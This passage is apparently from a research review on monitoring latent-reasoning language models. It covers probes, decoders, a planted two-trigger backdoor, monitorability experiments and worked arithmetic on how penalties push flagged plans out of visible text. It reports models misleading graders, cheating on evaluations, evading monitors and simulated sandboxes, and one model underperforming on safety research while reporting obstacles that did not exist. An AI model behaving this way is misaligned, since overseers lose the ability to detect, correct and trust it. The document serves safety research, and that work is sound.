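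Finding "48" in a latent step also doesn't show that the step computed it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared latent reasoning models with control models that had the same training schedule but didn't feed their vectors back. Patterns that earlier researchers had credited to latent reasoning also appeared in the controls and in untrained models that had to take the same extra steps. An auditor should therefore apply the same readout to a control model before drawing conclusions.

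### Training a decoder to write out each step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, trained a decoder alongside the latent reasoner. The decoder is a second language model with the same architecture. It receives one latent vector, $z_k$, and has to write the corresponding step of the worked solution, $s_k$, one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi\big(s_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, s_{k,<t}\big)$$

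The correction passes through the decoder into the latent vector, so the reasoner learns to produce vectors that contain enough information for the decoder to write out the step. After training, a developer can keep the decoder to inspect the latent steps or drop it, which leaves the reasoner as fast as before.

This training also raised accuracy on grade-school word problems, from 36.6% to 44.8% for a GPT-2 Coconut model but by only 0.6 points for CODI. Without it, Coconut's accuracy fell to 12.5% when Wei and colleagues increased the number of latent steps to five. The latent vectors had become nearly identical, and the logit lens decoded them mostly to numbers, with few of the operators needed to combine them.

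A decoder can produce a plausible step that the vector doesn't contain. SIM-CoT's decoder learned to write arithmetic, so it writes arithmetic whatever it receives. In one published example, a man delivers 600 newspapers, 198 to one district and 209 to another, and the user suggests that the remaining district gets 193. The decoder wrote lines such as 1980 − 198 = 1710, which is false and irrelevant, but the model correctly answered 193. The model may have copied the user's suggestion, or the decoder may have misread a valid calculation.

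A simpler decoder is less able to add information that isn't in the hidden vector. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map, which only multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, can reconstruct written reasoning steps with high fidelity. The work covers models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Describing vectors without knowing the right text

Both the SIM-CoT decoder and the linear map need written steps to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two language models. The verbaliser receives a vector and writes a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. After a start on summaries written by Claude, the two train together to reduce the reconstruction error:

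$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \big\rVert^2$$

AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. In the finished systems, the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors. This is the Anthropic tool that revealed unstated awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6. It also revealed the kind of step that an overseer would want to see. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but used one and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's text never mentioned a grader.

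The method should suit latent steps, since nobody knows the correct text for them. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on vectors from below the top layer of ordinary text models. Latent mode feeds back top-layer vectors, and in a long span each one follows many others, so a developer would probably have to retrain it on these vectors.

The descriptions also contain false details, though their general themes and claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more reliable. The tool can also miss things. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of testing than Claude's written reasoning did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions per transcript, but even the descriptions at positions next to Claude's written remark about being tested showed no sign of that awareness.

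Describing latent steps also takes a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter HybridAgent averaged 170 latent steps per mathematics problem. Describing every step would take about 85,000 tokens, roughly 180 times the combined number of text tokens and latent steps in the answer. An overseer could practically do this for a few suspicious spans, but not for every answer.

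### Linear and attention probes

Probes are much cheaper. A linear probe, like the one Yang and colleagues used on SWITCH, scores a single vector. An attention probe reads a whole sequence of vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and also learns which positions matter:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_v \cdot a_i), \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta_q \cdot a_1,\ \dots,\ \theta_q \cdot a_n)$$

The vector $\theta_q$ determines how much weight each position gets, and $\theta_v$ determines what the probe measures there. Training either kind of probe requires examples labelled with the behaviour of interest. A probe trained to detect cheating may instead respond to something that usually accompanies cheating, such as a difficult question, and its output doesn't show which of the two it detected.

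### Detecting reliance on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov compared several of these readouts on text and latent reasoners. All their models used Llama-3.2-1B. One reasoned in text, one answered directly, and two took six latent steps, one using CODI and the other using a version of SIM-CoT built on CODI. The tasks were grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

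The behaviour to detect was reliance on a hint. In the hinted version of each question, a user suggests an answer, which is always correct. If $\hat{y}_1$ is the model's answer with the hint and $\hat{y}_0$ its answer without, then

$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_1 \neq \hat{y}_0 \text{ and } \hat{y}_1 = y_{\text{hint}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model relied on the hint only if the hint changed its answer. A monitor is given only the run with the hint, so it has to infer what the model would have answered without it. The original latent models didn't use hints in mathematics, so Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all the models to use them and saved versions that relied on hints to different degrees.

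The simplest monitor flags every answer that matches the hint. Ferreira and colleagues also asked a 14-billion-parameter language model to judge the written reasoning, trained language models as text classifiers, and trained attention probes on the activations at the answer. For the latent models, they gave some of these classifiers text from the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder.

The table shows average AUROC. The "new" columns use datasets that the monitors didn't train on. The scores on familiar data come from subtracting the reported changes from the scores on new data, so they may be off by 0.01.

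| Model and monitor | Mathematics | New mathematics | Questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning: classifier | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Text reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: classifier, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: classifier with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: classifier, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
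| SIM-CoT: classifier with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: classifier with decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The probe on the answer was the best monitor overall. In mathematics, the logit lens nearly closed the gap between the latent models and text reasoning, while SIM-CoT's decoder added little. In question answering, neither helped much. The decoder turned almost every latent step into a fragment beginning with "People", and the lens produced mostly unhelpful words and stray letters.

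Written reasoning helped the classifier in mathematics because it often contradicted the answer. When the text model relied on a hint, its last calculation disagreed with its answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On the common-sense questions, the model could more easily write a plausible argument for the suggested option. Ferreira and colleagues tested this explanation by pairing the hint-reliant answers with reasoning from unrelated questions. With these obvious mismatches, the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

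Probes on the latent models transferred poorly to new questions. SIM-CoT's probe scored 0.53, barely above chance and below the 0.63 from checking whether the answer matched the hint. The probe on the model that answers directly still scored 0.88, so probes can work on these questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is latent. Their results on familiar data support this, but on the new questions, probe scores fell by 0.17 and 0.25 for the two latent models and by only 0.05 for the text model.

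The strong scores may also partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Because the hint is always correct, the model counts as having "relied on the hint" when it answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. After fine-tuning, CODI answered 94.5% of the mathematics questions correctly with a hint and 54.4% without one, so it relied on the hint for most of the questions it couldn't solve alone. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising questions that are too hard for the model. Running the same probe on the questions without hints would test this, because if its scores hardly changed, it would be detecting difficulty more than reliance.

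The best probe also reads the answer rather than the latent steps. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the latent steps, probes still found some of the signal and did better than logit-lens text in mathematics. If a hybrid reasoner uses tools, monitoring the answer could be too late, because the model may already have acted.

### A planted behaviour with two triggers

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested whether a probe can detect immoral latent reasoning behind a harmless answer. Ramjee built MoralChain, a set of 12,000 social scenarios, and GPT-4o wrote one moral and one immoral line of reasoning for each. Ramjee then trained a Coconut-style GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to respond to two special triggers in its input.

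One trigger "arms" the model. In training examples with this trigger, immoral reasoning was followed by a moral action, and latent steps gradually replaced the reasoning. The other releases the harmful behaviour, but only if the model is armed. The model chose a moral action 94.2% of the time with neither trigger, 91.7% with only the arming trigger, 93.8% with only the release trigger and 12.4% with both.

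Ramjee trained a separate linear probe for each of six latent steps, comparing runs that had both triggers with runs that had only the release trigger. The model's actions differed between these two groups. Ramjee then tested the probes on armed runs and runs with no trigger, where the actions were nearly always moral.

| Latent step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the new comparison | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.724 | 0.651 |

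Ramjee interprets the decline as planning followed by suppression, in which the model starts with immoral reasoning and then moves towards a moral answer. However, the runs in both comparisons differ by the arming trigger, so a probe could score well by detecting the trigger in the input. The score might then decline simply because the trigger's effect on the latent vectors naturally fades over six steps. A fair control would add a third trigger that has no effect on behaviour and check whether the probe flags it too.

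The experiment also doesn't show that the latent steps cause the harmful action. The model can still attend to both triggers in the input when it writes its answer, and detecting the pair then would be enough to produce the action. Swapping the latent vectors between armed and unarmed runs would test whether they affect it.

A planted behaviour in such a small model can still show that the latent vectors may differ from those in an ordinary run even when the answer is harmless, and that a simple probe can detect the difference given thousands of labelled examples. It can't show how often such behaviour arises without deliberate training, or whether it would be as easy to detect in a larger model that had learned it gradually. An auditor of a real model would also rarely know in advance which runs to label as armed.

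Even the first-step probe, which was right 89.4% of the time on equal numbers of armed and ordinary runs, would raise many false alarms in practice. If one answer in a thousand were armed and the probe had the same error rate on armed and ordinary answers, it would raise about 106 false alarms for every armed answer.

### Whether a readout survives further training

The most serious objection to all these readouts is that further training can change how the model represents its reasoning. A readout that worked before reinforcement learning may fail afterwards, and the failure could be hard to notice because the nearest-word method would still return words and a probe would still return a score.

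Zou and colleagues found that HybridAgent's latent steps were still highly readable after reinforcement learning, which provides some reassurance about ordinary training. But they had frozen the adapter, and the reward did not depend on the readout, so the model had no incentive to make its latent steps misleading.

A harder test would be to penalise the model during training for what a readout detects. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models learned to disguise their written reasoning or changed their activations to evade probes. They chose attention probes partly because earlier work had found them more resistant to such evasion. They consider it an open question whether probes can still detect reliance on a hint after such training, and neither their experiment nor Ramjee's tests this.

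A developer can at least check for the problem at each stage of training. This requires a behaviour that the developer can confirm without a probe, such as an answer that changes when a hint is removed. The developer applies the old probe to the new model and trains a fresh one. If only the fresh probe works, the information is still there but the model represents it differently. If both fail while the behaviour continues, a low score from that kind of probe is no longer evidence that the model is behaving well.

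## Checking whether the visible text is still enough for a monitor

Decoders and probes require access to a model's activations, which customers and outside auditors rarely have. Most of them can read only the transcript, so they need to know how much harder it is to oversee a model when part of its reasoning happens in hidden vectors.

Zou and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test of whether a hybrid reasoner's visible text is still enough for a monitor. They gave HybridAgent and a text agent of the same size 560 problems, 500 from MATH-500 and 60 from AIME. Another language model, the observer, then read each agent's text, tool calls and tool outputs. Where HybridAgent had used latent mode, the observer saw only the boundary tokens. HybridAgent wrote a little over half as much text as the text agent.

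### Four tasks for the observer

In the first task, a monitor predicted whether the agent's answer was right. Zou and colleagues used a weak monitor, GPT-4o-mini, on MATH-500 and a strong one, GPT-5.6 Luna, on all the problems. The weak monitor has to rely mainly on the transcript, while the strong one can solve many of the problems itself.

The next two tasks used only failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna looked for the first visible step that was wrong and wrote a hint, and the researchers checked its diagnosis against a reference solution. The agent then retried the problem with the hint. For comparison, it also retried the problem knowing only that its first answer was wrong.

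For the last task, the researchers deleted the final answer from the transcript and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out what the agent had answered. The table gives the results.

| Measure | HybridAgent, 8B | Text agent, 8B | HybridAgent, 14B | Text agent, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting correctness, weak monitor (AUROC) | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| Predicting correctness, strong monitor (AUROC) | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
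| First visible error located | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Diagnosis agrees with the reference | 97.6% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Extra failures fixed thanks to the hint | 9.1 points | 3.4 points | 5.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Gain in inferring the agent's answer | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The observer did at least as well with HybridAgent's shorter text as with the text agents' text on nearly every measure. Zou and colleagues write that HybridAgent's AUROC stayed within 0.022 of the text agents', but the gaps in their table are 0.068, 0.042, 0.026 and 0.001. The three larger gaps favour HybridAgent, so the mistake doesn't weaken their conclusion.

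The evidence for the leads is weaker than the evidence that there was no loss. Each agent got only about 60 to 90 MATH-500 problems wrong, so each weak-monitor score has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The lead at 8 billion parameters is therefore borderline, and the one at 14 billion could easily be due to chance. The 9.1-point gain from hints at 8 billion parameters amounts to about 11 problems.

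Zou and colleagues also report that HybridAgent's text contains 26% to 28% more key reasoning steps per 100 tokens than the text agent's. But there is so much less text that a reader sees fewer key steps in total. At 8 billion parameters, HybridAgent shows about 2.2 key steps per problem, over a third fewer than the text agent's 3.4. At 14 billion, it shows 2.4, over a quarter fewer than the text agent's 3.3.

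### How much of the score comes from the text

The strong monitor's scores are weak evidence about how informative the transcript is, because a model that can solve the problem only has to compare its own answer with the agent's. Even a monitor given only the problem's source dataset would score about 0.63 on the 8-billion-parameter HybridAgent, since the agent fails far more often on AIME. A useful control would show the monitor only the question and the final answer. Any improvement over the control's score would come from the visible reasoning.

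Python calls also stay visible, and on mathematics problems they can contain much of the calculation. An observer might do well by reading the code and its output, no matter what the agent's prose omits. Also testing the observer with the prose deleted would show how much the prose contributes.

The error-locating test has a more basic problem, because the observer looks for the first *visible* error. Suppose HybridAgent works out 4 × 12 in latent mode in the baker problem, gets 46, and then writes 46 − 30 = 16. The observer can correctly mark that line as the first wrong step in the text, but the mistake happened earlier, in the latent span, and the transcript doesn't show what went wrong there. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to correct the answer, but someone investigating why an agent took a harmful action would need to know what went wrong.

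The last measure has a similar gap. If the agent gets the multiplication right in latent mode and writes 48 − 30 = 18, anyone can infer that its answer is 18. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a stricter standard called coverage, which requires the text to contain all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. The baker transcript fails that standard because the multiplication is missing. It would do well on the paper's other measure, legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the text.

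### Correct answers and misconduct

The monitors in this experiment checked for wrong answers, so they could miss misconduct that produces a correct one. If an agent copied the expected answer from a test file, a monitor with perfect AUROC on correctness would still rate the transcript highly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work, including that the monitor catches harm. HybridAgent's mathematics problems involved no harm, so the experiment could not test that condition.

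The results also come from a model with no incentive to mislead its reader. HybridAgent's reward depended on correct answers, valid formatting and tool use, not on what its reasoning revealed. The reward did not include a monitor's verdict, which could have changed what the model left in text.

Its training labels also helped the reader, because they kept in text the steps needed to follow the agent's decisions. So the result is encouraging for developers who use similar labels, particularly because the text remained useful after reinforcement learning moved more of the reasoning into latent mode. It's weak evidence about SWITCH or VITAL, whose labels weren't checked for whether they kept those steps in text.

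Arithmetic missing from the visible text isn't necessarily a safety problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that written reasoning need not be complete or faithful, and that latent reasoning is acceptable on tasks that aren't dangerous. By that standard, the important question is whether the model can do the thinking behind a harmful act without writing it down, which mathematics scores don't measure.

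### A test of misconduct

To test this, researchers would give the agent tasks on which it could cheat, such as programming problems with an exploitable grader. The environment would record whether it cheated, so that the record didn't depend on what the agent wrote. One monitor would receive only the agent's actions, and another would also receive its text. The difference between their catch rates would measure how much the text helps.

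Seeing a text reasoner's written reasoning can help a monitor a great deal. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to GPT-5's written reasoning raised the rate at which monitors caught it doing a secret side task by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because they usually caught it without the summaries. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this gain would remain with a hybrid reasoner.

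Much of the material for this test already exists. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a suite of monitoring evaluations at OpenAI, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) released most of its datasets along with code for its metric, g-mean². The name refers to the squared geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The metric multiplies TPR, the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, by TNR, the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because its TNR is 0. The metric suits a comparison between two agents because neither rate depends directly on how often each agent cheats.

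A developer could also vary how much the model reasons without text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that can repeat their layers several times before each token. On eight tasks, it measures how well two monitors perform as the number of repetitions rises, one reading only the chain-of-thought and the other reading all the messages. It also checks whether task success or the length of the written reasoning could explain any change in monitorability, and finds no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in either one from four to eight repetitions.

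For HybridAgent, the equivalent would be to raise or lower the probability of the opening token. Checking for other explanations would matter even more, because blocking latent mode lowers HybridAgent's accuracy and makes it write more.

### Ordinary reasoning text is becoming less complete

Ordinary text models don't provide a complete record of their reasoning, so comparing a hybrid reasoner's transcript with such a record makes it look worse than it should. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. It found that newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. They also evaded monitoring more often than older models did when they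 were told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes and the monitor saw only their actions. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without writing a chain-of-thought and how well they can control their chain-of-thought when asked. Models whose base version predicts text better also reason better without a chain-of-thought, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can leave something out of its text won't necessarily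 do so. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more capable.

Latent mode is the kind of architectural change that concerns them, but text models can already do some reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers questions that take a person three minutes about half the time. For frontier models, this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. AISI's estimate for OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, was much longer, although the model may have seen some of the test questions in training.

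Models' control over their written reasoning has risen faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra controlled 60.9% of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Two earlier models did far worse: GPT-5.5 Thinking managed it 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra doesn't reason purely in text, because it repeats some of its layers, but OpenAI thinks this has had little effect on monitoring so far.

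Text models can also leave out the steps an overseer would most want to see. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five leading models tested in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations cheated at least once in 475 runs each. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step the monitor flagged. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

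*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model met about 10% of hidden grading criteria when a coding task was presented as safety research, and about 16% when a matched task was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI first noticed the problem in researchers' own sessions, where Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that this was strategic. Whether or not it was, Astra's text in most of those sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors flagged nothing.

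### Comparing a hybrid with imperfect text

A hybrid reasoner should therefore be compared with a text model that has the same base and training, on the same tasks, even though the text model's reasoning also omits things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 50% of the cheating by either model from actions alone, and that adding the text raises this to 80% for the text model and 60% for the hybrid. With a complete record, the monitor would catch 100%, so the hybrid falls short by 40 points. But the text model falls short by 20, so only the other 20 points can be due to the hybrid's training and latent mode.

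The test would need many examples of misconduct to measure such a difference. With 100 cheating runs from each agent, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 12 points either way. The two agents would also have to cheat in similar ways, or the monitor might do better on one only because that agent's actions were more obvious.

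## Testing whether penalised reasoning moves from text into latent mode

When a monitor catches a model planning to cheat, the developer may try to train the plan away by reducing the reward for any answer whose written reasoning the monitor flags. In a hybrid reasoner, this penalty applies only to text. If the model can do the same reasoning almost as well in latent mode, training will push the model to use latent mode at the steps the monitor tends to flag. This shift from text to latent mode is called displacement.

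For penalised reasoning to move into latent mode, the model only has to try both modes during training and get more reward when it leaves less text to flag. It doesn't have to intend to conceal anything, or even know that a monitor exists.

### The arithmetic of one penalised step

Suppose the model can take a step in either mode. Let $a_T$ be the average reward for correctness after it chooses text, and $a_L$ the average after it chooses latent mode. The monitor flags the text version with probability $d$, and each flag costs $\lambda$. The average rewards are then

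$$R_T = a_T - \lambda d, \qquad R_L = a_L$$

Putting these into the gradient for a single switching decision gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = p(1-p)\big[\lambda d - (a_T - a_L)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability of latent mode and $\ell$ is its logit. Training makes latent mode more likely whenever $\lambda d > a_T - a_L$, which means that the expected penalty is larger than text's advantage in accuracy.

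The table uses invented values. Reasoning in text gives the right answer 80% of the time and reasoning in latent mode 76% of the time, and each flag carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Kind of step | Chance of a flag, $d$ | Text reward, no penalty | Text reward, with penalty | Latent reward | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Latent mode |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | Text |

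Without the penalty, reasoning in text gets 0.04 more reward than latent mode at both sensitive and other steps, so training favours text throughout. With the penalty, the sensitive steps move into latent mode and the others stay in text. The transcript then looks cleaner and still contains most of the model's ordinary reasoning.

With these values, a step moves into latent mode if the monitor flags it more than 8% of the time, since 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08. A monitor with many false alarms would therefore also move harmless reasoning on related topics out of the text, such as remarks about how a test works. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, and if $\lambda$ were above 2, even the steps with a 2% chance of a flag would move.

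GRPO makes this threshold less exact because it divides differences in reward by the spread of rewards within the group. When every attempt at an easy question is right, this enlarges even a tiny difference, as it does with a length bonus. A penalty of 0.005 could then have as much effect as one of 0.5.

### The other ways to avoid the penalty

A model can also avoid flags by rewording its plan or, as the developer wants, by giving it up. The next table compares these options for a model that can exploit a weak grader. The numbers are again invented, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

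| What the model does | Reward without penalty | Chance of a flag | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the exploit openly in text | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Plans it in text that looks harmless | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Plans it in latent mode | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Solves the problem honestly in text | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The penalty makes honest work slightly more rewarding than an exploit planned openly in text. A text-only model that never found harmless-looking wording for its plan would learn to work honestly, as intended. A hybrid reasoner can also plan the exploit in latent mode, which earns much more reward than honest work, and its supervised training has already taught it how to enter that mode.

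In this example, honest work gets a higher reward than the open exploit only if the penalty exceeds about 0.43, but moving the exploit into latent mode gets a higher reward than leaving it in text once the penalty exceeds about 0.07. Any penalty large enough to deter the open exploit is therefore also large enough to move it into latent mode. Other numbers could reverse that order. If latent mode succeeded only 30% of the time, moving the exploit there would require a penalty above 0.83, so a rising penalty would make honest work better than the open exploit first.

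### What happened when researchers penalised text models

The best-known evidence comes from text-only models. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, included a chain-of-thought monitor's verdict in the reward. According to Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, they found that this kind of penalty can suppress the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself.

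Later work found similar results. According to Zhou and Tao, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a model can keep the unwanted behaviour but stop discussing it when the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for results. MacDermott and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that adversarial training incentives made models harder to monitor. Controlling for accuracy matters because a more capable model might write less for innocent reasons.

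Penalties on the final output can also change the reasoning. According to Zhou and Tao, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues supervised only outputs and found that models learned to obscure their chains of thought, including on other tasks. This may be because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to keep something out of its answers can also keep it out of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this kind of indirect pressure.

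Penalties don't always fail. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained models against a monitor that read internal activations rather than text, the outcomes ranged from honest behaviour to evasion. According to Zhou and Tao, the models behaved honestly when both the monitor's penalty and the penalty for moving away from the original model were high enough. The second condition is a concern for hybrid reasoners because SWITCH, VITAL and HybridAgent all train without a fixed reference copy of the original model.

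Zhou and Tao's experiment shows that a low monitor score can be misleading. They trained an 8-billion-parameter text model on programming problems where it could pass the visible test without solving the problem. In six of their runs, the penalty depended on how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer. The final median monitor score was zero in all six, but the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 9% and 93%. These monitors didn't judge the meaning of the text, so the experiment isn't a direct test of penalising flagged thoughts. But it does show that a test for displacement has to measure the model's behaviour as well as its monitor score.

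### What carries over to a hybrid reasoner

Of these results, the effect of the reward is the most likely to carry over. A penalty on visible evidence favours any way of getting the same result with less evidence, whatever form the reasoning takes.

To escape the penalty, a text-only model has to keep its plan out of the words it uses to solve the problem, which may reduce its accuracy on a hard task. A better monitor might also recognise the new wording. A hybrid reasoner can instead move the step into latent mode, so that even a better monitor would find no trace of it in the text.

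Moving a plan into latent mode is also simpler to learn than disguising it in text. Disguising it means choosing many words differently, whereas SWITCH and HybridAgent can leave text mode by sampling a single token. VITAL's gate sets the mode at every step, so it could learn to skip only the few words that trigger a flag. HRPO has no switch, so the model would have to write bland words while the latent part of its input carries more of the reasoning.

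Evidence that models are bad at controlling their text offers limited reassurance. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* finds that models mostly fail to alter their written reasoning even when they have an incentive to evade a monitor. But those tests measure what a finished model can do on purpose. Reasoning moves into latent mode over many training updates, and each update only has to make one token slightly more probable.

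The reward in SWITCH and HybridAgent can't directly teach the model to produce better latent vectors. A penalty could make either model enter latent mode more often, but the model would have to do the sensitive step with the latent ability it already had, plus any improvement from shared parameters. In the penalty experiments on text models, by contrast, reinforcement learning could train every word the models wrote.

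Moving a penalised step from text into latent mode matters only if the step also affects the answer. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that a trained model's visible reasoning can omit what decided its answer. Tests of a hybrid reasoner therefore need a text-only control, because without one an experimenter could blame the switch to latent mode for omissions that would have happened anyway.

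### A bonus that counted only visible text

The optional length bonus in SWITCH is the closest thing to a text penalty on a hybrid reasoner. The bonus doesn't count latent steps, so it acts as a mild penalty on all text. Yang and colleagues continued training their logged run with this bonus and tested the model again on MATH-500.

| | Step 800, no length bonus | Step 1,000, with length bonus |
|---|---|---|
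| Visible tokens per problem | 1,919 | 1,276 |
| Problems with a latent span | 58% | 57% |
| Accuracy on those problems | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy on the other problems (calculated) | 79% | 61% |

The model wrote a third less but used latent mode on almost the same share of problems. The bottom two rows suggest that it used latent mode on different problems, since accuracy rose by about 8 points where it used latent mode and fell by about 18 where it didn't. The bonus requires a latent span, so training gave the model an incentive to open spans on problems it could already solve. The similar overall rate is therefore only weak evidence against displacement.

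The result is weak evidence either way. It comes from one run, and the settings for the bonus differed in other ways, including a higher sampling temperature. A single latent span earned the whole latent part of the bonus, so the model gained nothing directly from opening more spans. The bonus also treated every word alike, whereas if penalised reasoning moves into latent mode, there should be a difference between the words a monitor flags and the words it doesn't.

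The run also shows why the latent share can mislead on its own. If SWITCH took the same number of latent steps while its text shrank by a third, the latent share would rise by half even though no steps had moved from text into latent mode. A test for displacement should report the number of latent steps per answer as well as their share.

### Reasons the switch might stay in text

A developer can avoid creating the incentive by not penalising the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that when training rewards only correct results, the only pressure on the reasoning is to help reach them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) links this kind of training to better monitorability across different kinds of test, although monitorability often plateaus or declines with extended training.

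But leaving out the penalty doesn't ensure that a model writes down the reasoning that matters. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three text models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using flawed rewards for their final outputs and no penalty on their reasoning. One reward gave credit for exceeding a stated word limit, another for preferring one company's model when judging two equally good answers, and a third for code that passed only some tests. The trained models exploited these rewards in 87% of answers on average, compared with 5% for models trained with correct rewards. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploiting answers. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times too much.

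Exceeding a word limit or favouring one company takes almost no planning, so there may have been little reasoning to write down. The monitor also didn't see the outputs, and a simple word count would have caught the word-limit exploit. The finding still counts against assuming that unpenalised reasoning is readable. It also means that missing text in a hybrid reasoner doesn't prove that the reasoning moved into latent mode, because the same text might be missing without a penalty.

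Training can also put pressure on text without an explicit penalty. Korbak and colleagues list rewards for shorter reasoning, for a particular style and for avoiding offensive content. They also describe a slower effect, in which a developer uses a monitor to find loopholes in the training tasks, fixes them and trains again, leaving the loopholes the monitor missed. In a hybrid reasoner, these would tend to be the ones the model exploits through latent steps, even though the monitor's output was never part of the reward.

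Someone who builds on an open model may not know how much optimisation pressure was already applied to its chain-of-thought. *open weight training practices and implications for cot* reviewed published training details and found that many providers don't state this. Earlier pressure couldn't have trained the switch between text and latent mode, which didn't exist yet, but it could have taught the model to leave some things out of its written reasoning.

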